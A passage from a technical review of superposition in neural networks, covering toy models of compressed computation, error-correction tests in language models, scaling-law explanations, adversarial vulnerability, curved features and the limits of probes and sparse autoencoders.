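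In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained networks on universal AND, the task of making the AND of every pair of inputs readable. The standard setting had 100 inputs, exactly three of them active, and 1,000 neurons, about a fifth of the 4,950 needed to give each pair its own neuron. The loss was a squared error, weighted so that pairs with zero, one and two active inputs contributed equally, because the many pairs with no active input would otherwise have dominated the loss.

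The construction of Hänni and colleagues connects each neuron to a small random set of inputs. In the trained networks, every neuron had a substantial weight from every input, and nearly all its weights had one of two values, typically 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. There was no visible pattern in which inputs had which value.

To see how such neurons compute "French and dog", sort them by their weights for these two inputs, and suppose that each has a bias of 0.05. If the other inputs are zero, the activations are as follows:

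| Weights for French and dog | Neither | French only | Dog only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by 4 gives 1 in the last column and 0 in all the others, which is the AND. The third active input adds noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons of each type. The same neurons fall into different types for each pair of inputs, so all 1,000 neurons help to compute all 4,950 functions.

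This is essentially the readout that Hänni and colleagues used for layers with random weights. Newgas found that restricting the weights to two values improves the loss only by a constant factor over other random weights. So the pattern of readouts doesn't show that training found a special circuit in the first layer.

The networks kept this dense solution even with more than 4,950 neurons, when each pair could have had its own neuron. Newgas suggests that this is because averaging over more neurons reduces noise and weight decay favours spreading a computation over many small weights. He estimates that the variance of the error is on the order of k²/m for the dense solution and k/(√m (log n)²) for the sparse construction, where k is the number of active inputs, n the number of inputs and m the number of neurons. By these estimates, the dense solution is better if k is below √m/(log n)².

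But this estimate is inconclusive for networks of this size. With n = 100 and m = 1,000, the threshold is about 1.5, and three inputs were active. The estimate leaves out constant factors and rests on approximations that Newgas did not prove. At this size, the formula for the sparse construction also connects each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs, so the construction would barely be sparse.

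The dense solution needs sparse inputs. When about ten or more inputs were active, training tended to produce poor solutions instead, especially if the network had no more neurons than inputs. Some networks output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, which does not compute AND. In others, the first layer stayed at its initial values and the network relied entirely on the readout.

The readout had a separate set of weights for each pair, so the experiment limited only the number of neurons. It doesn't test Adler and Shavit's limit, which is on the number of parameters.

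### Channels for chosen ANDs

A network that has to compute the ANDs of only some pairs of inputs can organise its neurons around those pairs. Micah Adler and colleagues (2025) trained networks on formulas made of pairwise ANDs, with each formula using few of the possible pairs. Shi and colleagues report that the signs of the learned weights showed channels like those in Adler and Shavit's construction.

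Both inputs of an AND have positive weights to the neurons in its channel, so researchers can look for channels by checking the signs of the weights, without running the network. In the universal AND networks, a neuron's input weights look random, and its role in a particular AND depends on the readout.

### Detecting which inputs are active

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a network to detect which tokens are present in a weighted sum of the vectors for a few tokens. These tokens are chosen at random from a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. The network must ignore the weights, giving each token in the sum the same probability and all others a probability of zero.

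The trained network resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter is a row of switches, all off at first. Each item has its own random selection of switches, called its hash, and adding an item to the set turns on its switches. To check for an item, we see whether all the switches in its hash are on. The filter never misses an item in the set, but it gives a false positive if other items have turned on all of an absent item's switches.

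Suppose there are 289 switches, each of 10,000 tokens has a hash of 20 of them, and an input contains ten tokens. About half of the switches are then on. An absent token has all its switches on with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so about one input in a hundred produces any false positive. Adding one switch to each hash halves this rate, as long as the total number of switches also grows enough to keep half of them off.

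In the trained network, each token had large positive input weights to a random-looking set of neurons, which served as its hash. The output weights were negative at exactly the matching positions. Two tokens can raise the same neuron's input, so that input varies with the number of tokens and their weights. The hidden layer removed most of this variation, leaving something close to a record of which neurons were on.

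The network's errors also matched this explanation. In rare cases, the network gave an incorrect token about the same probability as the correct ones, and the correct tokens' hashes completely covered that token's hash. Tokens with one uncovered switch consistently received about the same, much smaller probability.

Most of the models described so far work best when their active features overlap as little as possible. Here, a network benefits when the tokens present do overlap, because they then turn on fewer switches, which makes false positives less likely. But too much overlap across the whole vocabulary would make tokens hard to tell apart.

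Gibson could not fully explain why the probabilities of the correct tokens are so nearly equal. The spread calculated from the hashes is larger than the network's actual spread. The post also offers no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

### Recognising names with and without superposition

A network can also find another way to solve a task that seems to call for superposition. Suppose it receives a first name and a last name and must output 1 if both belong to the same athlete, from a set of eight famous athletes. Eight neurons, one per athlete, would be enough, but six can do it if the athletes share neurons.

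Each athlete has a three-digit binary number, and each digit position has two neurons, one for 0 and one for 1. Each neuron has a bias of −1 and a weight of 1 from every first and last name whose number has that value in that position, so it is active only if both names match it. "Babe Ruth" activates three neurons, because both names have the same number. "Babe" with another athlete's last name activates at most two, because the numbers differ in at least one digit. A threshold of 2.5 on the sum of the activations therefore separates matching names from mismatched ones. For 64 athletes, the same method needs only 12 neurons.

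Another method needs only two neurons for any number of athletes. It gives each first name a different score and the matching last name the negative of that score, for example 1 for "Babe" and −1 for "Ruth". The sum s of the two scores is then zero exactly when the names match. Two neurons, ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), can detect whether s differs from zero.

The first method is computation in superposition. The three active neurons identify the athlete, so a later layer can read eight ANDs from six neurons. The second method only detects whether the pair is correct. All correct pairs leave both neurons at zero, so no later layer can identify the athlete from these neurons. The second method also needs scores precise enough to tell every wrong pair from a correct one.

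A trained network with six neurons used both methods. Some neurons responded to correct pairs, and others worked in twos to detect mismatches. A network with too few neurons for its task can therefore succeed without sharing them among functions, if it reduces the task to fewer functions.

### Loss, weights and interventions

How much a low loss shows about a network depends on which solution it is compared with. The figure of 0.083 was correct for the target ReLU(x), but the original network had a different target. Even with the right target, a low average loss may not show how the error is distributed across features. Measuring each feature's error distinguishes a network that computes all 100 functions moderately well from one that computes 50 perfectly.

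Even when a network's weights show how its neurons are shared, they don't always show what training contributed. A frozen random first layer led to nearly the same readouts in the universal AND networks. The input and output weights in Gibson's network were both trained and match at every position, which is harder to explain by chance.

Interventions test whether a proposed mechanism produces the output. Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing term, which let them attribute the advantage to it without knowing exactly how the network worked. The swap test of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim supports a more specific claim, that codewords determine which output responds. But it used the activations of one feature at a time, so it doesn't test how the network separates several overlapping codewords. The evidence that the network does separate them is its low loss on inputs with several active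 features.

All these networks compute in a single layer, and training adjusts their outputs directly for the task. In a deeper network, later layers have to use the results despite the interference in them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether training such a network would produce anything like the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues.

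## Do trained language models behave as the toy models predict?

Trained language models show several effects that the toy models predict, but each effect has at least one other plausible explanation. Later layers respond more strongly to some candidate feature directions than to mixtures of them, as error correction would require. Loss also falls as models get wider, at about the rate interference would produce. Other findings fit less well, since some features in language models lie on circles or curves, while the toy models give each feature a single direction. All the tests are indirect, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features.

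### Word pairs on shared neurons

Some of the earliest evidence came from neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes, each limited to a few neurons, to detect more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, neurons that responded to a compound word such as "social security" also responded to many unrelated word combinations, but a few of these neurons together could identify the compound word. In middle layers, some features, such as whether a text is in French, seemed to have dedicated neurons.

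Recognising a compound word amounts to computing an AND of two words, so the shared neurons resemble those of the universal AND construction. The mixture of shared and dedicated neurons also matches the one found in the small ReLU networks at intermediate sparsity.

However, the probes couldn't show how many features a layer holds, or whether later layers combine the same neurons. Hänni and colleagues proved that even a wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable, so a successful probe for a word pair is weak evidence of a learned circuit. A probe restricted to a few neurons is a harder test, because their proof relies on averaging over many neurons.

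### Are feature directions special?

A deep network that computes in superposition has to remove interference between steps while keeping the features. Its later layers should therefore react more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of directions.

In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel reported an early hint of error correction in GPT-2. Changes to the model's activations had almost no effect on later layers until they passed a certain size. Researchers call the flat part of this response an activation plateau. Error correction would produce plateaus, but so would equal robustness to small changes in every direction.

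Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether the direction of a change to a model's activations matters. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. They changed its residual stream, which is the vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. At layer 2, they rotated this vector towards a chosen direction without changing its length. They then measured how far this moved the residual stream at the second-to-last layer, and took the median over 30 short texts.

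For each pair of directions, they recorded how large a change had to be to leave the plateau, first along each direction alone and then along mixtures of the two. Let a and b be the parts of a change along the two directions, each divided by the amount that leaves the plateau when used alone. The changes that just leave the plateau lie close to a curve of the form

a^β + b^β = 1,

and the exponent β measures how special the two directions are. Suppose the network is equally sensitive to both. If β is 2, an equal mixture leaves the plateau at the same total size as either direction alone. If β is 2.4, the mixture has to be about 6% larger. If β is extremely large, each direction has its own independent threshold, and the mixture has to be 41% larger.

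### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

The curve comes from a model in which the response to a change v depends only on the sum

Σᵢ sᵢ |wᵢ · v|^β,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and sᵢ is the network's sensitivity to it. If β is 2, this sum equals vᵀAv for a single m × m matrix A. Such a matrix has m perpendicular axes with one sensitivity each, and the sensitivity along any other direction is a weighted average of these m numbers. Adding more features changes the m numbers but doesn't create any more of them.

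With an exponent of 2, the directions with the highest sensitivity form a single axis or a flat subspace. If two features both have the highest sensitivity, so does every mixture of them. If a feature is less sensitive than two others that are perpendicular to each other, some mixture of those two is more sensitive than it is. An exponent of 2 therefore can't make thousands of overlapping features stand out from their mixtures.

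A higher exponent can distinguish feature directions from mixtures of them, because the sum is smaller when a change of the same length is split between features. For two perpendicular features with sensitivity 1, a change of length 1 along either feature gives a sum of 1. A change of the same length split equally between them gives 2 × (1/√2)^β, which is 1 for β = 2 and 1/2 for β = 4.

### Which directions exceeded 2

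Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate features. Contrastive directions are differences between the average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33 of these, for 14 concepts such as gender and wealth, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. They used a search method called MELBO to find directions with an unusually large effect on later layers. They also took the 33 most active directions from a sparse autoencoder.

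The controls were random directions, the directions along which activations vary most (PCA), and averages of 30 differences between randomly paired texts. The last control matters most because its directions are built like the contrastive ones, but from text pairs with no shared concept.

| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
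| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

The exponents for the candidates exceeded 2, and those for the controls stayed close to 2. As the contrastive directions were rotated towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The contrastive result also held in five other language models, when the changes were made at later layers, and when the response was measured in other ways. The MELBO result is the least convincing, because its interval nearly includes 2 and the method selects directions for their large effects.

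The differences are small. At the median exponent for contrastive directions, an equal mixture has to be about 5% larger than a change along one direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true features would have a higher exponent, because their candidate directions only approximate those features. They checked this on a toy network that uses 1,024 neurons to remove noise from 4,096 to 16,384 known features. The known directions had exponents between 3 and 3.4. When they tilted the directions to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones, the exponents fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, about the same as in the language models.

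This toy network has random weights, with only two scaling factors tuned, and an unusual activation function. It shows that the method can detect error correction, but its design is so artificial that we can't use it to predict the exponent in a language model.

### Other explanations for the exponent

An exponent above 2 can occur without superposition. Suppose a layer has only as many features as dimensions, all perpendicular, and each feature has a neuron that responds only to signals above a threshold. A change along one feature leaves the plateau when it reaches the threshold, while a change along an equal mixture of two features has to be 41% larger to leave it. The exponent is then as high as it can be, even though no features overlap. The experiments support the claim that some directions are special, but they used only 33 contrastive directions in a layer with thousands of dimensions,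 so they don't show that there are more special directions than dimensions.

The correction might also work without fixed directions. Activations on ordinary text may lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and later layers might move stray activations back towards it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider this broadly compatible with their results. They also acknowledge that plateaus may be unrelated to error correction, although the difference between the candidates and the controls would still need an explanation.

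Finally, a direction with a high exponent isn't necessarily a feature. In preliminary experiments, they searched for the directions with the highest exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

### Why loss might fall as 1/m

As language models get larger, their loss falls as a power law over a wide range of sizes. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that superposition causes part of this pattern.

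The argument starts from the ReLU reconstruction model with a single active feature j. Every other readout i receives a false signal proportional to wᵢ · wⱼ, so its squared error is proportional to (wᵢ · wⱼ)². For unit-length directions, the smallest possible average squared overlap is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m, as in the earlier noise calculation. If training gets near this minimum at every width, doubling the width halves the squared interference and therefore the loss.

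This explains the exponent but not the size of the loss. With 10,000 features in 100 dimensions, the squared false signals from one active feature of value 1 would add about 100 to the loss, while leaving the feature out would add only 1. So the bias and the ReLU must remove nearly all of the interference. Liu and colleagues argue that removing it doesn't change the exponent, because the best biases should shrink in proportion to the overlaps, but they could not solve for the best weights and biases.

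The networks used to test the prediction had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions (m). An extra term in the training pulled all directions towards length one, to make the networks represent every feature. Feature frequency fell from the most common feature to the rarest in one of three ways: exponentially, as a power law, or linearly. The fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05, so the loss was close to proportional to 1/m in each case.

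### The role of feature frequencies

The result is different when the network represents the m most frequent features perfectly and ignores the rest. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^c, with c above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(c−1). At c = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

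Even when the network represents every feature, very unequal frequencies change the exponent. Liu and colleagues found that it was about 1 for c up to 1.5 and about 2(c − 1) above that. They explain the second value by assuming that only about m²/2 directions can all have small overlaps with one another, so the rarer features must overlap more. Those features contribute a loss proportional to 1/m^(2(c−1)).

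This explanation is incomplete. The measured exponent matches the term that falls faster, but if the loss were a sum of two terms, the slower one should dominate in wide layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that when frequencies are very unequal, training prioritizes the most frequent features, so the rare ones determine the loss. They present the rule as an observation and can't predict exactly where the change occurs.

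The 1/m rule also fails in narrow layers. Without the added term, Guo and colleagues found that the rule held only above the critical width, where the network represents every feature. They also point to a 2026 study of narrow language models trained to imitate a larger one. In models below a certain width, the loss stopped falling at a floor, and that width scaled like their critical width.

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) found an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01 in another superposition model, for widths from 32 to 512. The paper describes this as roughly inverse scaling, but inverse scaling would mean an exponent of 1, which is outside the margin of error. The exact exponent therefore seems to depend on details of the model.

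### The fit to language models

To apply the argument to language models, Liu and colleagues treat each token as a feature. The head, which is the last step of a language model, multiplies the final activation vector by a matrix with one row per token, giving every token a score. Each row acts as its token's feature direction. There are tens of thousands of tokens and at most several thousand dimensions, so the rows can't all be perpendicular.

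Language models are trained on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they give to the correct token, rather than on squared error. When overlaps are small, this loss can be approximated by a constant plus terms proportional to the overlaps and to their squares. Liu and colleagues argue that the terms proportional to the overlaps come from words that can follow the same text, such as "cats" and "dogs" after "I like", and don't depend on width. On this argument, the dependence on width comes from the squared overlaps, which average about 1/m.

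Token frequencies in the four text collections they examined follow a power law with c close to 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m. They then measured the loss of models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted

loss = C/m^γ + constant.

The fit used the same C and γ for all models and a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. It gave γ = 0.91 ± 0.04. A separate estimate for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, gave 0.88 ± 0.06. The average squared overlap between rows of the head also fell roughly as 1/m, though these measurements were noisy.

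### What the matching exponent does not show

The overlaps in the head are weak evidence for the account, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of about 1/m. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements cover only the head and don't show what determines the loss in the rest of the network. A language model presumably has many features besides its tokens, and the analysis did not examine the layers that hold them.

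A more serious problem is that wider language models are usually deeper too. If depth grows in proportion to width, a loss that falls as one over the number of layers also falls as one over the width. So we can't tell from an exponent near 1 whether width or depth caused the improvement.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, try to separate the two. They propose that the loss is a sum of four terms. Three are inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, the width m, and the number of layers, respectively, and the fourth is a constant for the unpredictability of text. They attribute the depth term to layers that do similar things and average out one another's errors. Under this formula, when a model has the ratio of width to depth that minimizes loss for its size, the width term is twice the depth term.

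This formula fits the Pythia and Chinchilla models well, but in the main analysis Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients. For Pythia, they estimated the width and depth coefficients and the constant from only six models, and they call this evidence less conclusive than the evidence on training time. In the Farseer family, width is exactly proportional to depth, so the width and depth terms can't be separated.

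A rival explanation is that the power law comes from the data. If the frequencies of skills or facts follow a power law and a model learns the common ones first, the loss also falls as a power law, with an exponent that depends on the data. The calculation is the same as for dropped features above. Liu and Gore suggest that each explanation may hold at a different stage of training. The statistics of language imply that loss falls as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent between 0.14 and 0.19. This matches early training, but the exponent later in training is closer to 1/3.

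A better test would keep the width fixed, change the feature frequencies, and check whether the loss responds as the interference account predicts. Shi and colleagues recommend testing predictions of this kind.

### Sensitivity to small input changes

Adversarial examples are inputs changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to cause a network to make a mistake. Superposition could contribute to them. Few features are active on ordinary inputs, so interference stays small, but an unusual input can slightly activate many features whose interference adds up on one readout.

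Elhage and colleagues measured their toy model's vulnerability to adversarial examples, changing inputs by at most a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the model became more than three times as vulnerable, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to extend this result to real networks because there are good explanations for adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

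Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Vulnerability to adversarial examples again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a clear dip when the features formed opposite pairs, probably because each feature then overlaps with only one other. Gorton and Lewis also trained the networks to resist adversarial examples, which reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, average interference was about half as large in a network trained this way as in an ordinary one. But the resistant networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features also seems to matter.

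For a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that differed in robustness. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with fewer features should be easier to reconstruct. The experiment doesn't rule out that robust training simplifies the activations in some other way.

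Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different conclusion with a different measure. They calculate each autoencoder direction's share of the total activation, qᵢ, and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ).

If 100 directions have equal shares of the activation, F is 100. If one direction has 90% and the other 99 split the rest equally, F is only about 2.2. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy models, it had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition.

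In trained image classifiers, robust training increased F for simple tasks in networks with plenty of capacity, and reduced it for complex tasks or small networks. Bereska and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the simple claim that superposition causes vulnerability. However, F depends on how evenly activation is spread over the directions and does not measure how much they overlap. A network could therefore represent more features and still have less harmful interference.

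The two results may also be compatible. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs that is hard for a network as small as ResNet18 to classify. Bereska and colleagues would also expect fewer features on a task that hard.

The most direct evidence comes from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study of class directions described earlier. They trained small classifiers with more classes than hidden dimensions and calculated from the overlaps between class directions which input changes should be most harmful. The harmful changes they found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. As correlations in the data made separately trained networks arrange their classes more similarly, the share of harmful changes that also worked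 on another network rose from 5% to 98%. With as many hidden dimensions as classes, the class directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

They also found the predicted pattern in larger image classifiers with a narrow layer added before the output, and the pattern became clearer as that layer got narrower. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for this kind of vulnerability. How much of the vulnerability of ordinary networks comes from superposition is still unknown, and none of these experiments tested a language model.

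### Features on circles and curves

The predictions so far assume that each feature has one fixed direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al.) reports exceptions. The open language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and the months of the year as points around another. A circle suits questions such as which day comes two days after Saturday, because moving forward one day is a seventh of a turn. Interventions on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use them to answer such questions.

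The circle of days can be described as seven features in a plane or as one feature with two coordinates. The first description is superposition, with 3.5 features per dimension. Neighbouring days then have an inner product of about 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 is enough to identify the day when only one is present. The second description needs no superposition. The capacity formulas in the earlier sections depend on n, the number of features, and the two descriptions give different values of n for the same activations.

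Toy models can also arrange separate features in a circle. In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, the months formed a circle even though each month was defined as a separate feature. The shape alone therefore doesn't show whether a circle is one feature or several. Evidence that a model computes with rotations supports treating the circle as one feature.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complicated case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, the model must track how many characters the current line contains. It represents this count as a position along a curve that bends through a few dimensions. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, then rotate the curve, which lets the model compare the count with the line width and estimate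 how much room is left.

A curve through a few dimensions is a compromise between two simpler ways to represent the character count. A model could store the count as the length of a vector in a single direction, but telling 100 counts apart would take either very long vectors or very precise readouts. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 100 dimensions. The curve uses only a few dimensions and keeps distant counts well apart, but neighbouring counts overlap strongly. This overlap resembles the interference in the toy models, except that it reflects a real similarity, since a line of 41 characters is almost the same as one of 40.

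Such features also make error correction harder, because rounding, as in the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues, would erase the small differences that the model needs for counting. To correct errors in such a feature, a model would have to remove deviations from the curve while preserving movement along it.

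## What does a feature direction found in a trained network tell us?

What we learn from a feature direction depends on how researchers found it. A linear probe can show that a property can be read from the activations, and a sparse autoencoder can show that a set of learned directions is enough to rebuild them. Neither result shows that the network uses the property, or that it writes the property along that direction. To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the activations and measure the effect on the network's output.

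### Reading and writing directions

In the toy models, wᵢ is a writing direction, because the network adds it to the activations when feature i is active. A probe estimates a reading direction, a vector whose inner product with the activations gives the feature's value. The two directions can differ when features overlap.

Take again the feature "French" with the direction (1, 0) and the feature "date" with the direction (0.6, 0.8). If their values are f and g, the activations are (f + 0.6g, 0.8g). Reading along French's own direction gives f + 0.6g, which includes interference from dates. Reading along (1, −0.75) gives

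(f + 0.6g) − 0.75 × 0.8g = f,

which is exactly right. This reading direction is perpendicular to the date direction and about 37 degrees away from the French one.

The difference matters for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding (1, 0) inserts one unit of French and nothing else. Adding the reading direction (1, −0.75) inserts 1.56 units of French and removes 0.94 units of date, because

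(1, −0.75) = 1.5625 × (1, 0) − 0.9375 × (0.6, 0.8).

If the output then changes, the missing date may be the reason.

The best reading direction also depends on the data and the noise. If a probe's training texts contain no dates, every vector whose first coordinate is 1 reads French perfectly on those texts, including (1, 5), which would read a date as 4.6 units of French. The exact reading direction has length 1.25, so it picks up 25% more noise than (1, 0), which can be more accurate if dates are rare.

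Researchers often estimate a writing direction by subtracting the average activations of texts without the feature from those of texts with it. This gives (1, 0) if dates are equally common in both groups. But if half of the French texts and a tenth of the others mention a date, the result is (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.24, 0.32), which is partly a date direction. Matched prompts, like those used to find the contrastive directions in the previous section, reduce this problem.

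When a network has more features than dimensions, a reading direction usually can't be perpendicular to the directions of all the other features, so a probe picks up some interference. The reading direction can also be far from the writing direction, as in the extreme example by Garg and colleagues.

### What a probe's score shows

A probe can succeed on a property that the network doesn't use or never learned to compute. A probe for "French and dog" could succeed before any training, because wide random layers already make such ANDs readable. Running the same probe on an untrained copy gives a baseline for what training added, but later layers may still not use something that training made easier to read. A linear probe can also do poorly on a property that is present, as in the earlier example of two opposite features in one dimension.

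Researchers also describe a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Shi and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who found coherent patterns in such inputs about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. A coherent pattern is therefore weak evidence that a direction is special to the network.

### How sparse autoencoders try to undo superposition

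A probe can only test for a property that researchers have already named. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without such a list. It has the opposite shape to the toy models, which squeeze n features into m dimensions, because it expands m activations into a much longer list of numbers and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = ReLU(Eh + b),  h′ = Dz + c.

The entries of z are called latents. The columns of D are the candidate writing directions, and the rows of E are the matching reading directions. In a common version, training minimises

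‖h − h′‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

where the second term penalises activity and keeps most latents at zero. Other versions keep only a fixed number of the largest latents. If the activations really are sparse sums of feature directions, the hope is that the columns of D will match them.

This is harder than compressed sensing, where the directions are known and only the feature values have to be estimated. An autoencoder has to estimate both. At best, it can recover the directions up to their order and scale, since doubling a column of D and halving its latent gives the same reconstruction.

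Methods for finding feature directions are guaranteed to recover the true ones only under specific assumptions. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that one variant of the sparse autoencoder does so if the activations follow an assumed model. Cui and colleagues (2025) analysed cases in which they could solve for the best autoencoder exactly, and found that it recovers the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions. If a function is a sum of terms that each depend on the input along a single direction, someone who can choose the inputs and observe noisy outputs can recover those directions under certain conditions, even if there are more directions than dimensions. An autoencoder has less information because it usually receives only activations from a sample of text.

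To apply such a guarantee to a language model, we would have to show that the model's activations meet the assumptions, or that the guarantee still holds when they are slightly violated. Features that lie on circles or curves violate the assumption of one direction per feature.

### Why good reconstruction does not identify features

Suppose a layer has only two features, "French" with the direction (1, 0) and "dog" with the direction (0, 1). Each feature has a value of either 0 or 1. An autoencoder with one latent for each feature reconstructs every input exactly. When both features are active, its latent activations add up to 2.

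Now add a third latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71). The following encoder also rebuilds every input exactly, where h₁ and h₂ are the two activations:

- z₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), active for French without a dog
- z₂ = ReLU(h₂ − h₁), active for a dog without French
- z₃ = √2 × ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), active for French with a dog.

On inputs with both features, only z₃ is active, with a value of about 1.41, so the penalty is lower than with two latents, even though the network has no third feature. French is now divided between z₁ and z₃, and no single latent is active for all French text, which is an example of feature splitting. Researchers choose the number of latents in advance, and a larger autoencoder has more room for such combinations, so we can't infer how many features the network has from the number of latents.

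Absorption occurs when one feature implies another. Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has the direction (0, 1). A text about a dog then has the activations (1, 1), and a text about another animal has (1, 0). With separate latents for the two features, the sparsity penalty for a dog text is again 2. The penalty falls to 1.41 if the dog latent has the direction (0.71, 0.71), which includes the animal direction, and the animal latent is ReLU(h₁ − h₂), which is zero for dogs. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the latent that seems to stand for animals responds to cats and horses and misses every dog, so using it to detect animals would produce systematic errors.

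Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied both effects in *A is for Absorption*. Tang and colleagues (2026) analysed the training objective and found that several sets of directions can be equally good solutions to it, and that it can produce absorption. In both examples above, the wrong latents have a lower loss than the right ones, so better training wouldn't recover the right ones.

### Autoencoders with nearly random directions

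Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much common evaluations depend on learned directions. They trained some autoencoders with the decoder directions fixed at their random starting values and others with the encoder fixed instead. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move only slightly from their starting values.

One evaluation replaced a language model's activations with their reconstructions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The soft-frozen autoencoders closely matched ordinary trained ReLU autoencoders and sometimes did better, while the fully frozen versions did modestly worse. In another evaluation, which used probes limited to five latents, the frozen versions trailed the trained ones by 3 to 8%.

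Nearly random directions score about as well as trained ones, so these scores are poor evidence that the network itself uses the trained directions, though they don't prove that those directions are meaningless. The error-correction experiments in the previous section are better evidence, because later layers responded differently to autoencoder directions than to random ones. But that comparison used completely random directions, and soft-frozen ones would make it a stricter test.

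### Weights that exist only because of overlap

Even if we knew every true feature direction, it would still be hard to read a network's circuits from its weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note with preliminary experiments, describes this problem.

Suppose a later neuron with input weights (1, 0) promotes the French word "le". The connection from a feature to this neuron is the inner product of the feature's direction with these weights, which is 1 for French, 0 for dog and 0.6 for date. These connections are called virtual weights, because the network doesn't store them as separate numbers. The network may have learned nothing about dates and "le", and the 0.6 is an interference weight, which exists only because the date direction overlaps with the French one.

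Olah and colleagues studied such weights in the ReLU reconstruction model, which they treat as a circuit that copies each feature to its own output. The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, copying needs only the 100 diagonal weights, and the other 9,900 are interference. If all directions have length one, the bound on squared overlaps from an earlier section implies that these 9,900 weights have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2.

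They consider two ways to separate the real weights from interference. One compares the virtual weights with ideal ones from a larger model in which features don't have to share dimensions. The other sets a single virtual weight to zero; if the loss doesn't rise, the weight wasn't helping.

Comparing separately trained models can also help distinguish real weights from interference weights. In two copies of the small model trained from different random seeds, the real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. An earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model found a similar pattern in the weights between features and output tokens.

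Interference weights are not always small, which makes them harder to remove. In that language model, the real and interference weights of a feature for base64, a way to write data as text, overlapped in size. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues trained a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, to compute ReLU(Ax − 0.1), where A is a matrix of random connections between features, most of them zero. Its real and interference weights also overlapped.

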